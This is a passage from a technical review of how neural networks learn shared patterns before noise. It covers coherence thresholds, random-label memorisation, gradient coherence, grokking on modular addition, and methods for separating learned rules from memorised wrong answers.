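where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. (Gradient coherence is a different quantity.) If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. Above 1, it learns the category more accurately the higher C is.

The signal-to-noise ratio is 1 if, for example, a category's items have its features 60% of the time and the background rate is 20%. At that ratio, in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1,600 / 1,265, or 1.26, and the network learns it. The network does not learn a category of 30 items and 30 features, which has a coherence of 0.71.

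The network doesn't need to be given the groupings of items or features in advance. Psychologists had worried that this problem is circular, because finding a category's members requires knowing its features, and vice versa. The network learns both at the same time, and learning each improves the other.

A category's coherence also depends on the size of the whole table. If the table has twice as many items and twice as many features, and the additions are all irrelevant, the coherence of the 40 × 40 category falls to 0.63 and the network no longer finds it. If the category also doubles in both directions, its coherence is twice its original value. The threshold for word pairs similarly rose with the number of candidates.

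Saxe and colleagues are too generous when they describe the threshold as strikingly permissive and say that a network can easily learn the 40 × 40 category. They measure success by the correlation between the true membership list and the pattern in the network. For large tables, the standard formulas of random matrix theory, the branch of mathematics behind the threshold, give a correlation of only about 0.5 for this category. The correlation would be about 0.9 for a category of 80 items and 80 features, which has a coherence of 5.06.

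A high score does not guarantee that a category is real. If a software fault added the same 40 features to 40 unrelated records at the same rates, the resulting block would also score 1.26. An arbitrary fact is in effect a category of one item and one feature, and it scores only 0.003 in the same table even if it is certain. The threshold separates patterns by strength, so true and false patterns can fall on either side of it.

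### Noise patterns and early stopping

A table filled in at random also decomposes into patterns, some of them fairly strong. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a background rate of 20%, the strongest chance pattern has a strength of about 28.6, excluding the one that describes the average item. When the table contains the 40 × 40 category, that category's pattern has a strength of about 28.8. Learning time depends on strength, so the network learns the category and the strongest chance pattern at almost the same time. The pattern for the 80 × 80 category has a strength of about 38.5, and the strongest chance pattern takes about 30% longer to learn.

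With enough training, the network learns the remaining patterns as well, until it reproduces every cell of the table. By then it has also memorised the individual cells of categories below the threshold, although no single pattern identifies those categories. Memorising the table increases the network's error on held-out data. Suppose a researcher observes the same items again, with fresh noise. A network that predicts 0.2 for every background cell has an average squared error of 0.16 on those cells in the new table. A network that has memorised the first table predicts 0 or 1 for each background cell and disagrees with the new table 32% of the time, so its error is 0.32.

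A developer can avoid some of this by stopping training after the network has learned the strong patterns but before it has learned most of the noise. Andrew Lampinen and Surya Ganguli extended the theory to this problem in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018). They derived formulas for a linear network's training and test error as functions of training time, number of examples, starting weights and signal-to-noise ratio, and the formulas matched simulations.

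Early stopping thus performs part of the selection, but gradient descent does not determine when to stop. A developer usually decides that by monitoring the error on held-out data, which provides information that the training examples do not contain. Early stopping also discards weak patterns that are true. If training stopped at 2.6τ, the four-item network would give the flying salmon a score of 0.38. Where a strong pattern is false, as with the stamped records, early stopping keeps it and removes the weaker, true patterns that might contradict it.

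### Patterns in real text

The theory predicts that a network learns broad categories first only if they form the strongest patterns in the data. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) tested whether they do in ordinary text. They used WordNet, a database that links each noun to the broader categories it belongs to, and found that words close together in it co-occur more often, after correcting for how common each word is. From this they proved that the strongest patterns should separate broad branches of the hierarchy and weaker ones finer branches. In an example with organisms, the first informative pattern in word2vec vectors separated plants from animals, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees.

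Nava and Wyart repeated the test on many small hierarchies of 15 words each and found a clearly better match with the predicted patterns than when they shuffled the words. The output vectors of Google's language model Gemma 2B also matched. The researchers looked only at finished vectors, so they confirmed that the ingredients of the theory are present in text but did not test the order of learning. Some strong patterns in text are not hierarchies. Nava and Wyart cite Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, for cases where the vectors form a circle, as for months, or a map, as for cities. Saxe and colleagues had already shown that a linear network can learn rings and grids as well as trees.

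Analogies are a more direct sign that coherence differs from co-occurrence. In word2vec, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) set out to explain several earlier observations, including that analogies already appear in the strongest co-occurrence patterns, and that they persist when researchers remove from the corpus every word pair that takes part in the analogy, such as "king" with "queen". The direct count for those pairs is then zero, but the relation remains because the words' links to the rest of the vocabulary support it.

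### Broad before specific in language models

Evidence about the order of learning in language models is more mixed. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed the training of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI transformer. When the model learned a grammatical construction, it showed behaviour that applies to a whole class of words before behaviour specific to individual words. Different abilities also appeared abruptly, one after another. Both findings fit the linear theory.

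*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) seems to show the opposite. It compared features inside a Pythia model at different stages of training. Early features mainly detected surface details such as suffixes and irregular plurals, while later ones responded to more abstract functions, such as names of people and places or nouns formed from other words. The conflict is partly verbal. In the theory, a model learns a pattern early because it is strong in the data, and a suffix that occurs on thousands of words is a strong pattern even though a linguist would call it superficial. Irregular plurals fit this explanation less well, since each follows a pattern that few other words share.

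In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of whether shared structure governs what a language model learns. They invented eight creatures with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree of four close pairs. Creatures closer in the tree shared more properties, which were also nonsense words. They then continued training Pythia and OLMo 2 models on a mix of the models' normal training data and sentences stating these properties, which made up about 2–4% of the text.

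The researchers also gave one creature a property that the text never mentioned for its closest relative. The model gave this property a higher probability for the relative than it gave to properties of more distant creatures. The internal vectors of the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights also grouped the creatures into exactly the right tree. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, the preference for close relatives disappeared. The training text still included the test property, so its spread to the relative must have depended on the other properties the two creatures shared.

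The paper calls this spread correct because it follows the tree, but the same inference led the network to attribute flight to the salmon. The text never stated that the relative had the property. The inference is true only if the property belongs to the pair rather than to one creature, and the training sentences would be the same in either case.

The preference gradually disappeared after Sobotka and colleagues stopped adding sentences about the creatures and continued training on ordinary text. Models that had seen more ordinary text before the experiment developed a stronger preference, but larger models developed a weaker one from the same data. The Pythia models ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and the larger ones memorised the individual facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a model which can store each fact quickly has less need to represent what the creatures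 have in common. They have not tested this explanation separately from model size. The linear theory does not settle it either, because its formula for learning times includes the strengths of the patterns and the starting weights but not the number of hidden units.

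## Networks trained on random labels

A linear network learns weak patterns late, but with enough training it learns all of them, including the noise. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that the image classifiers of the time could also fit random labels.

### The random-label experiment

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. One photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck" and another "ship". The labels stayed the same throughout training, so a network could memorise them, but nothing in a photograph helped to predict its label. The researchers left the networks and the training settings unchanged.

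A small version of Inception, an image network from Google, fitted 100% of the random labels with its 1.6 million weights. It classified 9.8% of the test photographs correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When the same network was trained on the correct labels, again without regularisation, it also fitted 100% of the training photographs, but it classified 85.8% of the test photographs correctly. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. It classified 0.11% of the test photographs correctly, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

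These results undermined the usual explanation of generalisation, that a model can fit only a limited range of patterns. If a model is too limited to fit random labels, a good fit to real data is evidence that the data contain a pattern. But these networks score 100% on the training data whether the labels are real or random. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents this as a puzzle, because the networks generalise well on natural data even though the experiment implies that they are not simple models.

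Regularisation did not resolve the puzzle. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, removing weight decay and random image cropping lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 89.1% to 85.8%. However, a version of AlexNet, an older image network, failed to fit the random labels when Zhang and colleagues turned weight decay on.

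When only some of the labels were randomised, the networks still fitted every training label, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. A network could therefore learn from the correct labels and memorise the random ones in the same training run.

### Shared patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied how networks learn before they reach a perfect training score. They trained a network 100 times from different random starting weights, each time for one epoch (a single pass through the training data), and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When the researchers replaced the images with noise, error rates varied between examples no more than expected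 by chance. This suggests that real examples are easy when they fit patterns that many other examples share.

In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. During this second phase, a growing share of held-out images lay so close to a class boundary that an imperceptible change could change the prediction. Regularisation slowed the second phase more than the first. Dropout worked best, reducing the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. Regularisation can therefore delay memorisation, although Zhang and colleagues had shown that it doesn't prevent it.

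Arpit and colleagues described the patterns that networks learn early as "simple" but did not derive the order of learning from the training procedure. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that this order had been explained in detail only for linear networks.

### Agreement between gradients

In gradient descent, training examples affect one another only when the procedure averages their gradients. Chatterjee proposed in *Coherent Gradients* (2020) that this averaging explains why networks generalise, and Chatterjee and Zielinski developed the idea into a theory in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022).

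An example's gradient is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss on that example. (Mathematicians define it with the opposite sign.) Each training step moves the weights by the average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i(w_t),$$

where w is the list of weights, η is the learning rate, m is the number of training examples, and g with the subscript i is the gradient of example i. If many examples push a weight in the same direction, the average push is large. If only one example pushes it, averaging divides that push by m. The weights that reduce the loss on many examples therefore change fastest. Once the network has fitted those examples, their errors and gradients are close to zero, and the remaining examples dominate the average. This accounts for the order that Arpit and colleagues observed.

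A training procedure is algorithmically stable if replacing one training example with another from the same source hardly changes the resulting model. Removing one example hardly changes a direction that hundreds of examples support, but it eliminates a direction that only that example supports.

Stability leads to generalisation. Suppose a researcher trains one model on a set that includes a photograph of a frog, and a second model on the same set with that photograph replaced by another. The frog is a training example for the first model and a new example for the second. If training is stable, the two models are nearly identical, and so are their losses on the frog. On average, then, the model does about as well on new photographs as on its training photographs.

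Zhang and colleagues had already ruled out the strictest form of this explanation, uniform stability. It depends only on the training procedure, so it is the same for correct and random labels and cannot explain why only correct labels lead to generalisation. Chatterjee and Zielinski make stability depend on the data, through how much gradients agree.

### Four examples and one shared feature

Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate the theory with a linear model and four training examples. Each example has one private feature, which no other example has, and one feature that all four share. Every label is 1 in the version below. (Some inputs and labels in the original are negative, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.) The model has a weight for each feature and predicts the sum of the weights of the features that are present. If r is the error, which is the same for all four examples, the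 gradients are:

| | Private weight 1 | Private weight 2 | Private weight 3 | Private weight 4 | Shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | r | 0 | 0 | 0 | r |
| Example 2 | 0 | r | 0 | 0 | r |
| Example 3 | 0 | 0 | r | 0 | r |
| Example 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | r | r |
| Average | r/4 | r/4 | r/4 | r/4 | r |

The shared weight grows four times as fast as each private one. All the weights start at zero, and training stops when the shared weight reaches 0.8 and each private weight reaches 0.2, so that the shared weight and any one private weight add up to 1. A fifth, held-out example has the shared feature and a private feature that never appeared in training. The model predicts 0.8 for it, close to the correct value of 1. With 99 training examples instead of four, the prediction would be 0.99.

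The "random" version of the data has no shared feature. Each private weight then grows to 1, and the model again fits all four training examples perfectly but predicts 0 for the fifth example.

The result also depends on the starting weights, as in the example of peanuts and chilli that always appear together. If training on the "real" data started with a weight of 1 on every private feature and 0 on the shared one, every error would be zero and the weights would never change. Chatterjee and Zielinski accept this and cite experiments in which specially constructed starting weights made networks generalise worse on unchanged data.

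To measure agreement in larger networks, they define gradient coherence as

$$\alpha = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_i g_i \right\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lVert g_i\rVert^2},$$

which is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length of the individual gradients. It equals 1 when all the gradients are identical. It equals 1/m when they are all perpendicular and equally long, which means that a small step along one example's gradient leaves the loss on every other example unchanged. Multiplying α by m gives the number of examples that each example "helps", counting itself.

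In the four-example data, the average gradient has a squared length of 4 × (1/4)² + 1 = 1.25, in units of r², and each individual gradient has a squared length of 2. So α is 0.625, and each example helps 2.5 examples, counting itself. A step along one example's gradient reduces the loss on each of the three others by half as much as on that example, so the total reduction is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times the reduction on that example alone. In the random version the gradients have nothing in common, so α is 0.25 and each example helps only itself.

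### Measurements on photographs and noise

Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, once on ImageNet and once on a copy in which noise replaced every image. They used no explicit regularisation and measured coherence on samples of 50,000 examples. The network fitted both training sets but generalised only from the real one. On real photographs, the number of examples that each example helped began near 1, peaked at about 40 within the first few epochs, stayed around 20 while the loss was falling, and returned to about 1 at the end of training. On noise, it usually stayed below 5.

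This result shows that agreement and generalisation occur together, but not that agreement causes generalisation. A more direct test is to remove the directions that few examples support. In the four-example data, replacing the average gradient with the median of each column does this. Three of the four entries for every private weight are zero, so its median is zero, while the median for the shared weight is still r. The model then learns only the shared weight and predicts exactly 1 for the held-out example, whereas on the random version it learns nothing.

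For ImageNet, Chatterjee and Zielinski averaged the gradients within groups of 256 examples and took the median of three such averages. On pure noise, ResNet-50 failed to learn any of the training data, although it memorised the same data under ordinary averaging. When noise replaced half of the images, the network learned the real half but not the noise. The gap between its training and test accuracy was 25.9 percentage points, compared with 77.1 under ordinary averaging.

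This intervention is the best evidence for the theory, because it changes only how training combines the gradients. It had a much smaller effect on unaltered ImageNet, where the gap shrank from 47.2 points to 43.3. Either most overfitting on real photographs comes from directions that more than a few examples support, or a median of three large groups is too crude to remove those with weaker support. The method also can't distinguish a wrong label from a true fact that appears only once, such as a friend's birthday, because only one example supports each.

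The theory also interprets easy examples differently, as those whose gradients agree with those of many others. Chatterjee and Zielinski built one training set from the ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 reliably learned early and another from those it learned late. Coherence was higher in the easy set, and the network generalised better from it. A network trained on the hard photographs classified only 17% of the easy ones correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on other easy photographs. This counts against the explanation that easy photographs are simply far from any boundary between classes, because a network trained on hard ones should then classify them well. When the researchers trained on one photograph at a time, easy and hard ones took about equally long to learn, which suggests that difficulty depends on an example's relation to the rest of the data.

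### Objections to the theory

AlexNet is the hardest case for the theory to explain. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained it on noise images, each example helped about 40 others at the peak, as many as in ResNet-50 on real photographs. They reply that averaging over the whole network hides differences between layers. In AlexNet's first layer, coherence on noise stayed near the minimum, so this layer was fitting each image separately. Coherence on real photographs was also more than twice as high at its peak and came earlier in training. The reply is plausible, but they looked at individual layers only after the overall figure had contradicted the theory, and the theory doesn't predict in advance which layer will matter.

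Their mathematical guarantee is also weak. It limits the expected gap between training and test loss after T steps to

$$|\text{gap}| \le \frac{L^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}(1+\eta_k\beta)\right]\sqrt{2\,(1-\alpha_t)},$$

where L and β describe how quickly the loss and its gradient can change as the weights change. The formula has the right general form: the limit is lower with more examples, shorter training and higher coherence, especially early on. But if each example helps 20 in a sample of 50,000, α is only 0.0004, and the square root is 0.02% below the value it would have with no coherence at all. This cannot account for the difference between real photographs and noise. Chatterjee and Zielinski call the bound extremely loose and useful only for its qualitative message. They suspect that measuring coherence layer by layer would give a tighter one.

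A more basic limitation is that gradient coherence gives a misleading cue the same advantage as a real regularity, even though it can explain why training favours common patterns over coincidental ones. If the four training examples are photographs of rain and the shared feature is an umbrella, the umbrella's weight grows to 0.8, as before. Algorithmic stability does not prevent this, since it concerns only new examples from the same source.

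### What memorising networks do with new images

If each memorised label depends on one example, the rest of the network's behaviour might depend on its starting weights. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, 20 on the same set of random labels, and 20 on images made of random pixels. The networks trained on correct labels made similar predictions on test photographs. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs but disagreed on new ones, and they disagreed more as each network became more confident. Their predictions for a test photograph were spread evenly over the ten classes.

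This result rules out one simple picture of memorisation, in which every network gives a new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph and all the networks measure similarity in the same way. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had reached a similar conclusion, that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". A developer could also use disagreement as a check that needs no labels, by training several networks and distrusting the predictions on which they differ. But the check would miss a misleading cue that all the networks had learned, because their predictions would agree.

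Attri and Guth also found that networks memorised random labels in fewer epochs when they were trained on more examples. They fitted the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy with the formula a + b/n, where n is the number of training examples. For random labels, a is 34.7 and b is about 75,000, which gives about 59 epochs for 3,125 examples and 36 for all 50,000. This is surprising if the network stores each label separately, and Attri and Guth take it as a sign that learning some examples somehow helps the network learn other, unrelated ones.

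A simpler explanation may be that the network has to process a fixed number of examples to get started, which takes fewer epochs when the data set is larger. Multiplying the formula by n shows that the network processes a × n + b examples in total, so b could be this fixed number. With constant training settings, b was nearly the same for correct labels, random labels and random pixels, which fits this explanation. Measuring whether the gradients agreed would help to decide between the two explanations, but Attri and Guth did not do this. The effect may also depend on the network. Arpit and colleagues had found that a simpler network trained on noise images needed more epochs as the data set grew.

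### When memorisation begins

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) followed memorisation epoch by epoch. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, after replacing some labels with a randomly chosen wrong digit. The table gives averages over ten runs of 200 epochs each.

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when the network had memorised half of the wrong labels | Final test accuracy |
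|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 20.0% |

Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the network briefly got 86.3% of the test digits right. About 20% of the sevens still have the label "7", while each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 9% of them. The correct label is therefore the most common one, and the examples that carry it push the weights in a consistent direction. In an earlier experiment on MNIST, Chatterjee had also seen a network learn correctly labelled digits faster than mislabelled ones.

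Baygorrea and Gomes also measured how much label noise ended up in the predictions. They calculated how much information a prediction gives about the assigned label when the true digit is already known, as a share of the maximum. By the end of training, this share was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training digits. On test digits with freshly drawn wrong labels, it was at most about 0.03, and close to zero after correction for sampling error. The low test result was inevitable, because no network can predict labels drawn at random after training, so it confirms that the measure works. The contrast between the two results shows that the memorised noise is specific to the training examples.

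Baygorrea and Gomes tested whether a quantity called statistical complexity could warn developers who don't know which labels are wrong that memorisation is about to start. It is zero when a prediction is completely uncertain or completely certain, and highest in between. When up to 40% of the labels were wrong, its average over the training set peaked several epochs before memorisation began. When 60% or more were wrong, it peaked during memorisation, too late to serve as a warning. It was also a poor stopping signal when the wrong labels followed a pattern, with each mislabelled digit given the label of the next digit.

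Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap*, instead used the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on held-out data. Across 2,700 training runs on 30 data sets, the gap in the first 15 epochs predicted how strongly a network would memorise after epoch 35, with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is high partly because it compares an early gap with a later one in the same run. The method requires held-out examples with trustworthy labels, which the noisy training set doesn't provide. On photographs that paid workers had mislabelled by mistake, the epoch at which the gap appeared was more informative than its size.

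Wrong labels can also contain a pattern. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every training digit a randomly chosen wrong label, the network got only 0.5% of the test digits right, far below the 10% expected from guessing. No seven was ever labelled "7", for example, so the network learned to avoid the correct answer. When the researchers drew the labels from all ten digits, including the correct one, this pattern disappeared and test accuracy was 10.1%. The network also memorised fewer of these labels, 86% compared with 96% when the labels were always wrong.

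## Arithmetic with wrong answers mixed in

The digit networks that Baygorrea and Gomes trained lost accuracy on new digits as they memorised wrong labels. This leaves open whether a network can hold a rule and a set of unrelated exceptions at the same time, and whether anyone can separate the two after training. Arithmetic suits this question better than images because it has an exact rule, whereas nobody can write down the exact rule that links a picture to its label. Researchers can mix as many wrong answers as they like into the training data.

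### A rule learned late

The usual task is modular addition, which works like a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and the clock starts again after 12. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 gives 37. The addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to learn from the table that 50 comes after 49.

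Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on tables of this kind in *Grokking* (2022). In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on held-out questions stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking". Early stopping helped with noisy photographs, but here a developer who stopped at step 10,000 would have kept a network that had memorised half the table and could do little better than guess on the other half.

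That run did not use weight decay, which many accounts give as the cause of grokking. In other runs, weight decay more than halved the number of training examples needed, compared with most other settings. The network never learned some rules. For the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised its training examples but failed on the others, even when it was trained on 95% of the table. The answers follow an exact rule, but within that amount of training, the network did no better on the unseen ones than if they had been random.

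### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The network's answers to held-out sums became correct after about 10,000 epochs, long after it had memorised the training sums.

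The network had turned addition into rotation. On a clock face each hour takes up 30 degrees, so nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five more hours are a turn of 150. The total is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network does the same with 113 positions, on five circles at once. For the sum a + b, each circle gives a candidate answer c the score

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right),$$

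where k, the frequency, is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around that circle. The correct answer always scores 1. The five frequencies in this network were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single circle would leave close rivals: at frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and that rival only 1.4.

The network's accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, and rose slightly when they removed all the others. They repeated both tests on earlier versions of the network and found that the circuit, the set of weights that performs the rotation, had grown gradually while accuracy on held-out sums barely changed. Accuracy jumped only later, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner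 workings of networks, describes grokking as the setting with the most complete demonstration of tracking a mechanism before behaviour changes.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the late change as a competition between circuits. The loss falls when the model gives correct answers more confidently, which requires larger outputs, but weight decay penalises large weights. Training with both therefore favours the circuit that produces the largest outputs for a given size of weights.

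Memorising takes more weight with every additional answer, while a rule takes the same weight however many answers it covers. In the data set with one shared feature and four private ones, fitting the four labels with private weights alone takes a total squared weight of 4, and fitting 99 labels that way would take 99. The shared weight alone fits either set with a squared weight of 1. The rotation circuit takes more weight than a single shared feature, so it takes less than memorising only above some critical number of training examples.

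Varma and colleagues confirmed two predictions of this account. A network that had already learned the rule went back to memorising when they continued training it on too few examples. Networks trained on close to the critical number of examples settled at an intermediate accuracy on held-out sums. The account does not cover the run without weight decay, where something else in the training must have favoured the rule. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, saw no grokking in their set-up without regularisation. A false rule that fitted as many examples equally efficiently would have the same advantage as a true one.

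### Corrupted sums

A correct rule can't produce a wrong answer, so a network trained on a table with errors has to store each error separately or fail to reproduce it. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97. They replaced the answers to 35% of these 4,704 sums, about 1,650, with random numbers.

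| Weight decay | Accuracy on the training table, errors included | Accuracy on new sums | Wrong answers in the training table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Stored |
| 5 | 70–90% | Near 100% | Partly stored |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Replaced by the correct sums |
| 20 | Guessing | Guessing | Lost, together with the rule |

The first row shows that a network can hold both the rule and more than a thousand unrelated exceptions. In the third row, the network first learned the whole training table, including the exceptions. Its accuracy on that table then dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%, because it began giving the true sum wherever the table had an error. In the last row, the network also learned the rule, but its weights kept shrinking until nothing was left. Weight decay can thus remove the exceptions during training and keep the rule, but only if the developer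 chooses the right strength.

The amount of correct data matters as well. With very few training sums or very many errors, the network memorised the whole training table and guessed on new sums. Other forms of regularisation, such as dropout and batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network), could also make this simple network ignore the errors. In a one-layer transformer and a three-layer network, only weight decay did so completely.

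### Splitting the network afterwards

Doshi and colleagues also tried to separate the rule from the exceptions in the network trained without weight decay. Each neuron has one weight for every number from 0 to 96, and for the rotation method these weights have to rise and fall in a regular wave. A Fourier transform splits any list of weights into waves of different frequencies. The neuron's score, called the inverse participation ratio, is

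$$\text{IPR} = \sum_k s_k^2,$$

where s with the subscript k is the share of the total squared strength at frequency k. The score is 1 if a single frequency has all the strength and 1/97 if 97 frequencies share it equally.

The neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring one. When the researchers deleted neurons one at a time from the bottom of the ranking, the network stopped giving the wrong answers it had been trained on but kept its accuracy on correct training sums and on new ones. When they deleted from the top instead, the network lost the rule but still gave the wrong answers. So in this network, different neurons handled the rule and the wrong answers. To find these groups, the researchers had to know that the rule is periodic, which they had learned from the mathematics of the task and not from the training table.

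Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested whether such a split still works in harder conditions. Their networks had up to 4,097 neurons and used ReLU, a common function that turns negative signals into zero. They trained on half of the table modulo 113, with up to 80% of the answers wrong. Besides the periodicity score, they used one that assumes nothing about waves:

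$$\text{strength} = \max|w| \times \phi\big(\max|u| + \max|v|\big).$$

Here u and v are the neuron's weights for the two numbers in the sum, w contains its weights for the possible answers, and φ is ReLU. The product is the most the neuron could contribute to any answer.

Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by each score. They took the group from the top of the ranking that did best on a separate set of sums with correct answers, and the smallest group from the bottom that could still reproduce the errors to a chosen accuracy. In wide enough networks the two groups did not overlap. Keeping only the top group raised accuracy on new sums, mainly when there were few errors, and the general score worked about as well as the periodicity score. But a developer who had only the corrupted table could not find either group this way, because deciding how many neurons to keep requires trustworthy answers,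 and finding the group that stores the errors requires knowing which training answers are wrong.

Liu and Lu got much better results by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron instead of deleting whole neurons. Networks trained with 80% wrong answers then answered new sums almost perfectly, while the discarded frequencies mostly reproduced the errors. So the networks had learned the rule, but the stored errors had obscured it in the output. They could learn it because, as with the mislabelled digits, the correct answer was still the most common one. It appeared in 20% of the sums, while an answer that was off by any particular amount, such as 7, appeared in 0.7%.

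This filter forces every neuron into the shape of a wave, but that shape alone isn't enough for addition. Each neuron has one wave for the first number, one for the second and one for the answer, and addition works only if the starting points of the first two add up to that of the third. Liu and Lu found that this relation held approximately in the trained networks. The filter doesn't impose the relation, so training must have produced it.

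The filter's success also suggests that deleting neurons helped so little because many neurons carried part of both the rule and the noise. Doshi and colleagues had an easier test because their network already answered new sums almost perfectly, and they only had to remove the errors without damaging it. Liu and Lu also tried a version of the filter on a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer. Accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and the share of wrong answers that the network reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%, so the separation was far from complete.

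Multiplication shows how much these methods depend on knowing the task. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p gives the same table as adding modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed. Multiplication is therefore as regular as addition, but its waves do not appear when the numbers are in their usual order. On this task, selecting neurons by strength brought a noticeable improvement, but selecting them by periodicity did not.

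Liu and Lu report that, at the start of training, their networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the correct ones, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that networks learn shared patterns before noise. They suggest that when every step uses the whole training set, each example in the smaller, noisy group can get a stronger push. They repeated the test on MNIST digits with 5% wrong labels, and after one epoch the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels but only 2.86% of the correct ones. The MNIST result is not evidence of early memorisation, because a network that is right 2.86% of the time gives one of the nine wrong digits the other 97.14% of the time, and so matches a randomly chosen wrong label in 10.8% of cases without having memorised any. By the second epoch, the network matched 46% of the correct labels.

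### When the exceptions are true

Doshi and colleagues say that the network "corrects" the corrupted sums, which is fair because everyone agrees on what the sums should be. A list of English past tenses also has a rule (add "-ed") and some entries that break it. If training made every entry follow the rule, it would fix typing errors but also turn "went" into "goed".

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a learner that has to memorize such entries. Each input is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label, +1 or −1, follows a rule, which is the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers with hidden weights. With probability ε, the label comes from a coin toss, and they call the example a fact. The learner does not know which examples are facts. It is tested on applying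 the rule to new inputs and on returning the original label when it sees a fact's input again.

Half of the coin tosses agree with the rule by luck. The training data are therefore statistically identical to data in which every label was meant to follow the rule and somebody flipped a fraction ε/2 of them by mistake, so no training method can tell the two cases apart. The researchers differ in how they score the result. When a network gives the rule's answer where the training data had another one, Doshi and colleagues count it as a corrected error, while Farné and colleagues count it as a forgotten fact.

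A linear model does badly on the combined test. Even with the exact hidden weights, it would get half of the facts wrong, because they were set by coin tosses independent of the rule. It can fit more of the facts only by making its estimate of the rule less accurate.

Kernel regression has more capacity. It predicts an input's label from the input's similarity to each training example, which it computes with a formula called the kernel. When the inputs are long lists of random numbers, any two of them overlap only slightly, and only two properties of the kernel matter. The first, μ₁, measures how strongly similarity responds to this slight overlap, which the model uses to learn the rule. The second, μ⋆, measures the extra similarity that an input has only with itself. Like the private features in the four-example data, it lets the model store one example's label with almost no effect on predictions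 for other inputs.

For squared error, accuracy on the rule depends on the strength of regularisation, λ, only through the sum λ + μ⋆². It is best when

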